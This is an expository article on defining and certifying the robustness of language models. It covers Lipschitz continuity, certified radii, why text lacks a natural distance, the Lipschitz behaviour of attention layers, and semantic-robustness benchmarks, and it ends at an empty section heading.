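# Defining robustness for language models when text has no natural distance

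## What do robustness, continuity and certification mean?

Robustness, in machine learning, is the stability of a model's behaviour under small changes to its input. A spam filter is not robust if one misspelt word gets a fraudulent message through, and neither is an image classifier whose label flips when the pixels change imperceptibly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such flips for every image network they studied, on every image they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Much research since then has tried to prove that no such alteration exists within some distance of a given input. The standard method for images is based on Lipschitz continuity, a nineteenth-century idea. It is hard to apply to language models because it requires a distance between inputs, and there is no agreed way to measure how far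 apart two pieces of text are.

### A language model as a function

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Write $V^*$ for the set of all finite strings of tokens. The model is then a function

$$p : V^* \to \Delta(V),$$

where $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. For the input "The capital of France is", the output is one probability for every token in $V$, with most of the total on "Paris" if training went well.

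To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The same prompt can produce different texts on different runs if the program picks tokens at random, but it produces the same text every time if the program always picks the most probable token.

A class label is easier to obtain. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, one can compare the model's probabilities for those two words as the next token, or train a small extra layer that outputs one score per class. Both methods give scores $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$ for an input $x$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and the label is the class with the highest score.

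The model computes the scores from the string in many layers. It first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes new vectors from the previous layer's vectors, and these are that layer's representation of the input. Embeddings and representations are lists of real numbers, so ordinary geometry applies to them but not to the strings they came from.

### Distance and continuity

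Calling a change small requires a way to measure distance. In mathematics, this is a metric, a function $d$ that assigns a number to every pair of items and satisfies four axioms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists them as follows.

- Non-negativity: $d(x,y) \ge 0$.
- Identity: $d(x,y) = 0$ exactly when $x = y$.
- Symmetry: $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$.
- Triangle inequality: $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

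These four conditions are easy to meet. The discrete metric meets them by putting every two different items at distance 1, so it doesn't measure how much the items differ. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates, also meets them and is far more informative.

Given a metric on the inputs and another on the outputs, a function $f$ is continuous at $x$ if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that every input within $\delta$ of $x$ has an output within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. Continuity is too weak for safety purposes, because $\delta$ can be very small and can differ from point to point. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ is continuous everywhere, but its output stays within 1 of the original value only if the input moves by less than about 0.0005 near $x = 1000$, and less than about 0.0000005 near $x = 1{,}000{,}000$.

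Lipschitz continuity removes this freedom by fixing one exchange rate for the whole space. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that

$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L \, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

With $L = 3$, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Any $L$ that satisfies the inequality for all pairs of inputs is a global Lipschitz constant, and Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, call the smallest one the best. If the inequality holds only for pairs inside a region, such as a ball around one input, $L$ is a local constant for that region. The function $x^2$ has no global constant on the number line, but it has a local constant of 2 on the interval from 0 to 1.

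A classifier's label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so an image classifier that ever changes its answer cannot be continuous, let alone Lipschitz. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that people who speak of a Lipschitz classifier mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Brau and colleagues call a classifier $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. Checking this directly would mean trying infinitely many images. A short argument using a Lipschitz constant makes the check unnecessary.

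Suppose that no score can move by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Let $c$ be the top class at $x$, and let the margin $m$ be the gap between its score and the second-highest score. Now move the input a distance $r$, to $x'$. The top score can fall by at most $Lr$, and any rival score $F_j$ can rise by at most $Lr$:

$$F_c(x') \ge F_c(x) - Lr, \qquad F_j(x') \le F_j(x) + Lr.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

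$$F_c(x') - F_j(x') \ge m - 2Lr.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $r < m/(2L)$. Within that distance, no other label can score as high as the original one, so the predicted label cannot change. The number $m/(2L)$ is a certified radius, and the argument that produced it is a certificate.

If the margin is 0.6 and $L = 3$, the radius is $0.6 / (2 \times 3) = 0.1$. If the two leading scores are 0.7 and 0.1, a move of exactly 0.1 could lower the first and raise the second until they tie at 0.4. Any smaller move leaves the original class in front.

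The literature often has $\sqrt{2}$ where this derivation has 2. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) bounds the movement of the whole score vector in Euclidean distance, whereas the derivation above bounds each score separately. If the vector moves a distance $t$, two of its coordinates cannot both shift by $t$. The gap shrinks most when both shift by $t/\sqrt{2}$ in opposite directions, so it shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,t$ and the radius becomes $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The two formulas are consistent, because $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector in this one and of each individual score in the one above.

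The certified radius is valid only if $L$ is a true upper bound. If a program estimates $L$ at 1.5 when the real value is 3, the formula returns a radius of 0.2 when only 0.1 is guaranteed. Brau and colleagues describe this happening in practice, when a flawed certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which researchers then found adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common method for computing layer constants approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius.

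A local constant usually gives a larger radius than a global one. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions alone determine the global constant. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, a local constant holds only in the region for which it was computed. If the constant is 1 within distance 0.15 of the input, a margin of 0.6 would suggest a radius of 0.3, but the certified radius is only 0.15.

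None of these properties depends on whether the label is right. If the model is confidently wrong at $x$, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A model may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its margins may be so small that the certificates are useless.

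### Worst-case, average and empirical claims

"This model is robust" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would refute it differs for each.

A worst-case claim covers every member of a stated set. The Lipschitz certificate, for example, guarantees that the label stays the same for all $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the radius refutes such a claim. A proven claim holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker finds $x'$.

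An average claim is that, for inputs or changes drawn from some probability distribution, the output moves little in expectation or stays the same with high probability. Even a rigorous proof of such a claim leaves room for disasters, provided they are rare. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes less than a tenth as large, chosen by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero. Good behaviour on typical changes is therefore weak protection against an attacker, who does not choose changes at random.

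An empirical claim describes the results of particular attacks. Someone may later find a better attack, and in this field someone usually has. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that many of the defences presented at one major 2018 conference turned out to be inadequate soon after the papers were accepted. Empirical figures are also usually averages over a test set, so one more adversarial example does not refute a statement like "90% accuracy under attack", which already allows for failures.

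Jung and Szyller tried to measure how much such an average can hide. They planted "canaries" in the training data, which were images near a decision boundary whose labels they had swapped. After training, they searched for small changes that would restore the original label. In one network trained to resist attacks, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images, while the search succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries the network had learned, under the same limit on the size of the change. This shows that the standard figure doesn't limit how vulnerable a network can be in the worst cases. Because canaries are artificial, the 91% doesn't estimate how often ordinary inputs fail.

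"Certified" usually suggests a worst-case claim, but two common uses of the term also involve averages or probabilities. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is an average over inputs, though each input that counts towards it has passed a worst-case test. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Its certificates hold only with a stated probability, say 99.9%, because there is a small chance that the random copies were unrepresentative and the radius is wrong. If the copies were representative, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, not just 99.9% of them.

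Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under any actual attack is an upper bound, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. An input that is neither certified nor successfully attacked may or may not be safe. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, which means that a failure to certify an input does not prove it vulnerable.

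### Why the approach became standard for images

An image is already a vector of pixel values, so the Euclidean distance between two images can be computed directly. This distance works fairly well for defining robustness at small scales because, as Szegedy and colleagues note, imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows.

An upper bound on $L$ for the whole network can also be computed from its weights. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector, the usual activation functions have constant 1, and a chain of layers has a constant no larger than the product of the individual ones. That product can be a very loose bound. Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no change to the input is doubled by all ten. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound was about 40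 times the true global constant. The gap between the global and local constants was a factor of only 1.13, and the gap between the local constant and the smallest successful attack was a factor of only 1.82.

Researchers responded by building networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so that $L = 1$ by design, and by training them for large margins. Both parts matter, because the distance an input can safely move depends on the size of the margin and on how fast it can shrink. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a single photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24.

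Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes very little computation, since it only requires running the network once and dividing the margin by $L$. The alternatives are slower. Exact verification, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists, is NP-complete for common networks, and Brau and colleagues consider it infeasible for real-time use on networks of any interesting size. Randomised smoothing works with any model but needs many runs per input.

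The guarantees are still modest. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter network with $L = 1$ on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. It labels 57.0% of test images correctly and certifies 41.2% as correct at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the size of the change when one colour value of one pixel moves by 36 of its 255 steps. A second version certifies 22.4% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the core layer type in today's language models, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Text also lacks the ready-made distance that pixels provide.

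## Why is Lipschitz continuity hard to apply to text?

Many metrics on text exist, but none reliably gives small distances to changes that shouldn't matter and large distances to changes that should. Researchers sometimes describe this problem by calling language "non-metrizable". Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) do so in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, which proposes knowledge continuity as an alternative to Lipschitz continuity. Taken literally, the term is wrong, because a space is metrizable if some metric generates its notion of nearness, and the discrete metric exists on any set, including the set $V^*$ of all strings. Sun and colleagues probably mean the weaker point about useful distances, since they also write that language has no "naturally-endowed" distance.

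### Why the existence of a metric does not help

Under the discrete metric, every function on text is continuous. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, we can choose $\delta = 1/2$. The only string within 1/2 of $x$ is $x$ itself, so the output cannot change. Even a classifier that assigns each string a fixed label by coin toss is continuous.

Lipschitz continuity is just as easy to obtain. If a classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, no score can differ by more than 1 between two strings, and any two different strings are exactly 1 apart. The classifier is therefore Lipschitz with $L = 1$. Its margin $m$ is at most 1, so the certified radius is

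$$\frac{m}{2L} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

No other string lies within the certified distance of $x$, so the certificate is valid but doesn't guarantee that the model gives any other string the same label.

A smaller $L$ does not solve the problem. If $L = 0.1$ and the margin at some input is 0.3, the formula gives a radius of 1.5. Every string lies within that radius, so the classifier must give them all the same label. A certificate under the discrete metric covers either one string or all strings, and it can cover all strings only if the classifier is constant.

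Part of this problem affects any metric with whole-number distances, such as the number of changed characters. Taking $\delta = 1/2$ again isolates every string, so every function is again continuous. Lipschitz continuity does impose some constraint under such a metric, because $L$ limits how much the output can change per unit of distance, and strings can be 1, 2 or 50 units apart.

For any classifier, one can also choose a metric that makes it look robust. The metric sets the distance between two different strings to 0.01 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. This satisfies all four axioms. Under this metric, strings less than 1 apart always get the same label, however bad the classifier is. A robustness claim is therefore informative only if there is some reason to accept the metric other than the classifier's own labels.

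### The right distance depends on the task

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am sad". They are equivalent when the task is to identify sentence structure, so a robust model should treat them alike. But treating them alike is wrong when the task is to classify sentiment, because they express opposite sentiments.

A single metric with a separate radius for each task can handle the pair "I am happy" and "I am sad". Measured from "I am happy", the radius for sentiment would be small enough to exclude "I am sad", and the radius for sentence structure would be large enough to include it. This approach fails once we add a third sentence such as "Happiness fills me", which has the same sentiment as "I am happy" but a different structure. Let $d_1$ be the distance from "I am happy" to "I am sad", and $d_2$ the distance from "I am happy" to "Happiness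 fills me".

- For sentiment, a ball around "I am happy" should include "Happiness fills me" and exclude "I am sad". This requires $d_2 < d_1$.
- For sentence structure, the ball should include "I am sad" and exclude "Happiness fills me". This requires $d_1 < d_2$.

No metric satisfies both, whatever the radii.

The same objection applies to images in principle, since Euclidean distance would be a bad metric for a task whose answer depended on the exact value of one pixel. But almost nobody cares about such tasks, so one range of small distances suits almost all tasks. Text has no comparable range. The smallest possible change to a text adds, removes or replaces one character or token. A reader can usually see this change, and it may reverse the meaning, as adding "not" often does.

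Distance is easier to define for a classifier's outputs, which are numerical scores, than for its text inputs, but the same difficulty returns when the output is also text. Brau and colleagues point out that nothing in the derivation of the certificate requires the inputs to be images. The margin argument would therefore work for a particular text task, given a metric suited to that task and a model with a usable Lipschitz constant.

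### Why attention has no global constant

Most language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers. An attention layer takes one vector per token and outputs one vector per token, each a weighted average over the whole text. Because the inputs and outputs are vectors, Euclidean distance can measure how far the outputs move when the inputs move, but the result may not imply anything about strings.

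Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors for a text of $n$ tokens. A single attention head, the basic unit of the layer, computes

$$f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij} V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top A\, x_j,$$

where training determines the matrices $A$ and $V$. The number $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The middle formula, called softmax, turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1.

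Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite global Lipschitz constant in any of the standard norms. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If three tokens have values $0$, $R$ and $-R$, and $A = V = 1$, the first token has relevance score 0 for all three. Its weights are therefore 1/3 each, and its output is the average of the three values, 0.

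Now move the first token from 0 to a small number $h$. Its scores for the other two become $hR$ and $-hR$, so the weights tilt towards $R$, and they tilt faster if $R$ is large. Each bit of tilt also moves the average further if $R$ is large. The two effects multiply, and the output initially moves at a rate of

$$\frac{2R^2 + 1}{3}$$

per unit of $h$. The rate is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and about 6,667 for $R = 100$. Since $R$ can be as large as one likes, no fixed $L$ bounds the rate. In the general case, the rate depends on the variance of the other tokens, which is also unlimited. Kim and colleagues showed that adding constant terms to the vectors before taking the products doesn't help.

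Lipschitz continuity is hard to apply here because attention multiplies inputs by inputs. The relevance scores are products of token vectors, and the resulting weights multiply the token vectors again. The softmax that turns scores into weights does not cause the difficulty. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that constant for all the standard norms, and Luo and colleagues also derive 1/2 for Euclidean distance, correcting an earlier figure of 1.

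The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the constant becomes infinite only if the vectors can grow without limit, and in a language model they can't. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls the missing global constant "not a significant limitation in practice", on the grounds that the input space is finite and therefore bounded. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, a model has only finitely many possible inputs, and any function on finitely many points has a finite Lipschitz constant. But a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and Kim and colleagues warned that knowing a function is Lipschitz does not mean knowing how large its constant is.

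### How large the constant is on bounded inputs

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out that size. In most transformers, a normalisation layer rescales every token's vector before it enters attention, so its length stays below some $R$ that depends only on the trained parameters. Under this restriction, they proved that the constant of one attention head satisfies

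$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n},$$

where $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. For the masked attention used in text generation, where each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, $n+1$ replaces $4n+1$.

The Lipschitz bound grows with the square root of the text's length, so quadrupling the length roughly doubles it. Many tokens can give most of their attention to the same token. If that token moves, all their outputs move too, and Euclidean distance adds up these movements.

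Castin and colleagues found a typical vector length of roughly 15.5 in one layer of BERT, an older language model. With $R = 15.5$ and both matrix norms set to 1, the bound for a single head is about 8,300 on a text of 100 tokens. Real models have many layers with many heads each, and the simplest way to bound the whole model is to multiply the layers' bounds together.

Castin and colleagues also proved that some inputs reach a rate of order $\sqrt{n}$ unless the text is astronomically long, so this growth is not just an artefact of a loose proof. They constructed vectors that reached this rate in BERT. On extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* of up to 100 tokens, the measured rate was lower and grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, doubling when the text became sixteen times as long. In a trained GPT-2, the rate sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer texts also had longer token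 vectors.

These measurements are slopes at individual inputs, so they describe only infinitesimal changes. A slope at one point can't certify robustness by itself, because the function may be steeper a short distance away. The measurements do show that sensitivity varies greatly between inputs. For example, if all the tokens in a text have the same vector and $V$ leaves vectors unchanged, the slope is exactly 1, however long the text is. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound that depends on how the attention weights are spread over the tokens, and turns it into a training penalty that lowers the local constant.

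Varying length is a particular problem for text. If every input has the same number of tokens, as in many image transformers, dividing the layer's output by a bound on its Lipschitz constant makes that constant at most 1. If inputs can be any length, the bound must hold for all lengths. The one that Castin and colleagues give grows exponentially with $R^2$, and they warn that dividing by it would badly damage the layer's ability to process short texts.

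Normalisation keeps vectors short by dividing each one by a measure of its spread, so it also greatly magnifies small changes when the spread is close to zero. Adding a small positive number to the denominator limits the magnification, but the limit may still be high.

### Transformers with enforced constants

Another approach is to change the architecture. Kim and colleagues replaced the product $x_i^\top A x_j$ with the negative squared distance between the two tokens after applying the same transformation to both. They proved that the resulting layer is Lipschitz on all inputs. If one measures change by the largest coordinate, its Lipschitz constant grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the text's length.

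They then trained character-level language models on newspaper text and compared their losses, where lower is better. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, the Lipschitz transformer did only slightly worse than the standard one, with a loss of 1.024 compared with 1.017. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which made its constant small enough that it could not amplify changes, raised the loss to 1.079. Adding layers recovered most of the difference, with a loss of 1.029 at sixteen layers, while standard attention failed to train beyond ten. However, a small constant for each attention layer does not give the whole model a small constant.

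Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole model. A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input, which can double the constant even if the block has constant 1. They replaced this sum with a weighted average, removed the normalisation layers, reduced the relevance scores in attention and, after every training step, limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They measured the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one token's vector.

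Their largest models had 145 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Proven upper bound on $L$ | Next tokens predicted correctly | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
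| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model lost almost half of its accuracy. Another version matched the standard model's accuracy but needed four times as much training text. Its bound of $10^{264}$ is useless for certification, because dividing any plausible margin by it gives a radius of practically zero.

The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than $10^{264}$, because the computation combines worst cases from layer to layer, as the loose product bounds for image networks do. The bound for attention also depends on how large the network's activations could become, and that worst case grows with depth too. When Newhouse and colleagues ran the model with the $10^{264}$ bound on 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. However, a certificate requires a proven bound, so it can't rely on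 these measurements.

Newhouse and colleagues got better results with a smaller model. They trained a transformer with about two million parameters on Shakespeare's text, and it predicted 60% of tokens correctly with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than a public baseline's 1.47, though they caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. It's not clear whether the trade-off at the larger scale comes from language itself or from their way of bounding the network.

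A more recent result suggests that the architecture need not be the obstacle. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) designed a transformer that treats its input as one token of interest, the query, plus a context made up of all the tokens. For any fixed context, of any length, the output moves no further than the query does. They also proved that, on bounded inputs, such transformers can approximate any function that outputs a single number, has this property, and is Lipschitz in the context. These results concern what the architecture can represent, and don't show that training would produce a good language model or that a good language model has this property.

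The constant of 1 also applies only to the query. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that some finite constant exists, but it depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs. They measure these changes by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the tokens' vectors must travel to turn one context into the other. Because this is an average, changing one token in a 1,000-token context counts for only a thousandth of the distance that token's vector moved. A model with a small constant under this metric could hardly change its output in response to a single "not" in a long document, even if the correct answer depended on it.

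Nobody can currently prove that all the blocks of a real transformer have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in a useful norm. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for certifying simplified copies of transformer blocks, therefore has to assume the Lipschitz property in its argument about whole models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to keeping training stable than to certification.

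### What better engineering could achieve

Unbounded attention, Lipschitz constants that multiply with depth, and loose bounds are engineering obstacles that better architectures and methods of calculation may remove. Choosing a distance between texts is a conceptual obstacle that would remain even if someone trained a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of $L = 1$ and no loss of accuracy.

A short calculation shows how the distance limits what engineering can do. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at distance $t$ whose correct labels differ, and a classifier that labels both correctly with margins $m$ and $m'$. On the way from $x$ to $x'$, the first class must go from leading the second by at least $m$ to trailing it by at least $m'$. The gap between two scores can change by at most $2Lt$ over that distance, so $m + m' \le 2Lt$, or

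$$\frac{m}{2L} + \frac{m'}{2L} \le t.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the two certified radii. The limit $t$ depends only on the metric and on which inputs need different labels. A better architecture or training method can bring the sum closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit.

For example, "happy" and "sad" may have similar embeddings, because embeddings reflect context and the two words occur in similar contexts. Then $t$ is small for "I am happy" and "I am sad", so at least one of these sentences has a small certified radius even under a perfect sentiment classifier. Certifying more rewordings of both would require a distance that puts "happy" further from "sad" relative to how far it is from its synonyms, but such a distance would be less suitable for identifying sentence structure.

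## What should a definition of robustness satisfy?

Because text has no suitable distance, researchers have defined robustness in other ways. Many definitions that sound reasonable give absurd results in simple cases. Eight tests detect most of these failures.

1. The definition is relative to a task.
2. Some models fail it, and a model can pass it without ignoring its input.
3. It lets the answer change when the correct answer changes.
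4. Rescaling a quantity inside the model does not alter the verdict.
5. It specifies whether it covers all inputs or an average.
6. It concerns texts that someone could send.
7. Someone can check it at realistic cost.
8. It agrees with Lipschitz continuity wherever a good metric exists.

The field has no standard list of tests for a definition of robustness. Some of the tests conflict, so a definition may have to do badly on one to do well on another.

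### Tasks and trivial verdicts

In a contract, replacing "must" with "may" turns an obligation into an option. *LexFlip* (2026) makes this swap in French, from "doit" to "peut", to test whether similarity measures detect a change in legal meaning. A classifier that sorts contracts by subject should give the same output after the swap, but one that extracts duties should not. A definition that treats every one-word change as small is therefore wrong for the second classifier, even if it suits the first.

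Replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the correct answer either. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". This sentence supports the conclusion that we should do something outdoors, and still does if "great" becomes "bad", because the suggestion is in the second half.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive language models are to rewording, defines two inputs as equivalent if they have the same expected correct answer, so equivalence depends on the task. It also reports an average similarity of 0.962 between original and altered inputs, as measured by a model. This is weaker evidence of equivalence, since a model may also rate "happy" and "sad" as similar.

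The discrete metric fails the second test because each of its certificates covers only a single text, or every text if the classifier is constant. A constant classifier satisfies almost any definition of stability, which is harmless as long as useful models can also satisfy the definition and researchers report accuracy separately.

### Why synonyms are not enough

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that language researchers borrowed their notion of robustness from image research and so tested a narrow range of changes. They distinguish two versions of this notion. Local continuous robustness requires the label to stay the same for every vector within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the embedded text. Local discrete robustness requires this only for the vectors within that distance that correspond to actual words.

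The continuous version fails the requirement to consider only texts someone could send. Almost none of the vectors in the ball correspond to a word, but any vector in it that flips the label refutes the robustness claim. The certified ball must then shrink to exclude that vector, and this may also exclude harmless synonyms.

The discrete version avoids this problem but covers only a small part of how people use language. Word substitution can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but not into "an enjoyable thriller". It can also produce "the movie was bad", because embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together.

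La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness instead. Their definition uses an oracle, an imagined judge that solves every input belonging to the task and rejects all others. A linguistic rule turns a text $s$ into a set $S'$ of new texts that contain some phenomenon, such as negation, and that the oracle accepts. Let $p$ be the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the new texts. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

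$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau$$

for a small tolerance $\tau$. The correct label may change under the rule. If the rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", a robust sentiment classifier has to change its answer.

To test this, they trained four kinds of small network on a standard set of film reviews, with 20 networks of each kind, and also fine-tuned BERT. They then generated sentences from templates with known labels. The table gives the average accuracy. Guessing would score about 50%.

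| Model | Ordinary reviews | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9% | 40.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Convolutional | 90.8% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 91.0% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| Self-attention | 89.6% | 47.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| BERT | 90% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 84.5% |

All five models look equally good on ordinary reviews. But BERT is semantically robust to negation at a tolerance of 0.11, while the recurrent network would need a tolerance above 0.43.

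Conventional robust training did not reliably help. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the output for a ball of embeddings and trains the network to keep them tight. With a ball of radius 0.001, the fully connected network's accuracy on mixed sentiment fell from 47% to 29%. The convolutional network's accuracy on negation rose from 38% to 50%, which is only as good as guessing. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the recurrent network's accuracy on it from 48% to 64%, but the same approach lowered its accuracy on sarcasm from 56% to 48%.

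These networks had only about 40,000 parameters each, and the template sentences are artificial, so the results are weak evidence about current models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found much better results for two larger models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored at least 0.96 for stability under changes that preserve meaning, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash scored at least 0.91. The main remaining failures involved conflicting instructions and questions with impossible premises.

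The conceptual argument doesn't depend on the size of the networks. A model can keep its label under every synonym substitution and still misread "not". Semantic robustness detects this failure, but it is an average over the generated texts, so it can't rule out rare failures. It also compares the model only with itself, so a model that was already guessing passes because its performance has little room to drop.

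### Stability when the correct answer changes

A definition that always rewards stability can make a model worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied "excessive invariance", in which a model's prediction stays the same when the true label changes. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human viewers, but models trained to be robust still label it 3.

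Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to a model with a certificate. For at least 87% of test images, the model provably gave the correct label to the original image and kept that label however an attacker changed the pixels, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 100 altered images automatically and 50 by hand, all within this limit, and had 40 people label them. On the automatic ones, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63%. On the handmade ones, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

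The proof was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that every image within the limit still showed the same digit. Two nearby inputs that need different labels can't both have large certified radii if the model labels both correctly. This model had a large radius around the first image because it mislabeled the second.

Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in text. They used a certified training method based on synonyms to train models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks, which are meant to change the correct answer without changing the model's, rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. As the weather example shows, an antonym does not always change the correct answer, so the model's unchanged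 answer may still be correct in some of these cases.

Training can reduce this trade-off, however. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT to move its representations of synonym versions closer to the original and those of antonym versions further away. Antonym attacks then succeeded about 35% of the time and synonym attacks about 26%, both lower than with normal training, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The certified method was still better against synonym attacks.

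Newer models can also be too stable. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems so that the solution is a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes return the answer to the original problem. One model correctly derived −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and gave the original answer, 20. Memorisation is a likely cause, since models made this error more often on older problem sets.

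Whether a definition allows for changes in the correct answer depends on what it compares the new prediction with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, identify three versions in the literature. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the true labelling, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered one. The alteration counts as a successful attack if

- $h(x') \ne h(x)$, under the prediction-change definition;
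- $h(x') \ne c(x)$, under the corrupted-instance definition;
- $h(x') \ne c(x')$, under the error-region definition.

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can differ sharply. For example, a perfect sentiment classifier changes its answer when someone adds "not" to "the film was good", and every definition except the error-region one counts this as a failure.

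The prediction-change definition can also make a bad classifier look good. Suppose that each input is a random list of features, each present or absent with equal probability. The correct answer is "yes" if two particular features are present, but the learned rule predicts "yes" only if 100 are. The formulas of Diochnos and colleagues imply that altering the rule's prediction takes about 50 changes on average, but making the prediction wrong takes at most three. A typical input has only about half of the 100 features, so the rule predicts "no". If an attacker adds the two features that matter, the correct answer becomes "yes", but the rule still predicts "no".

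### Closeness according to an oracle

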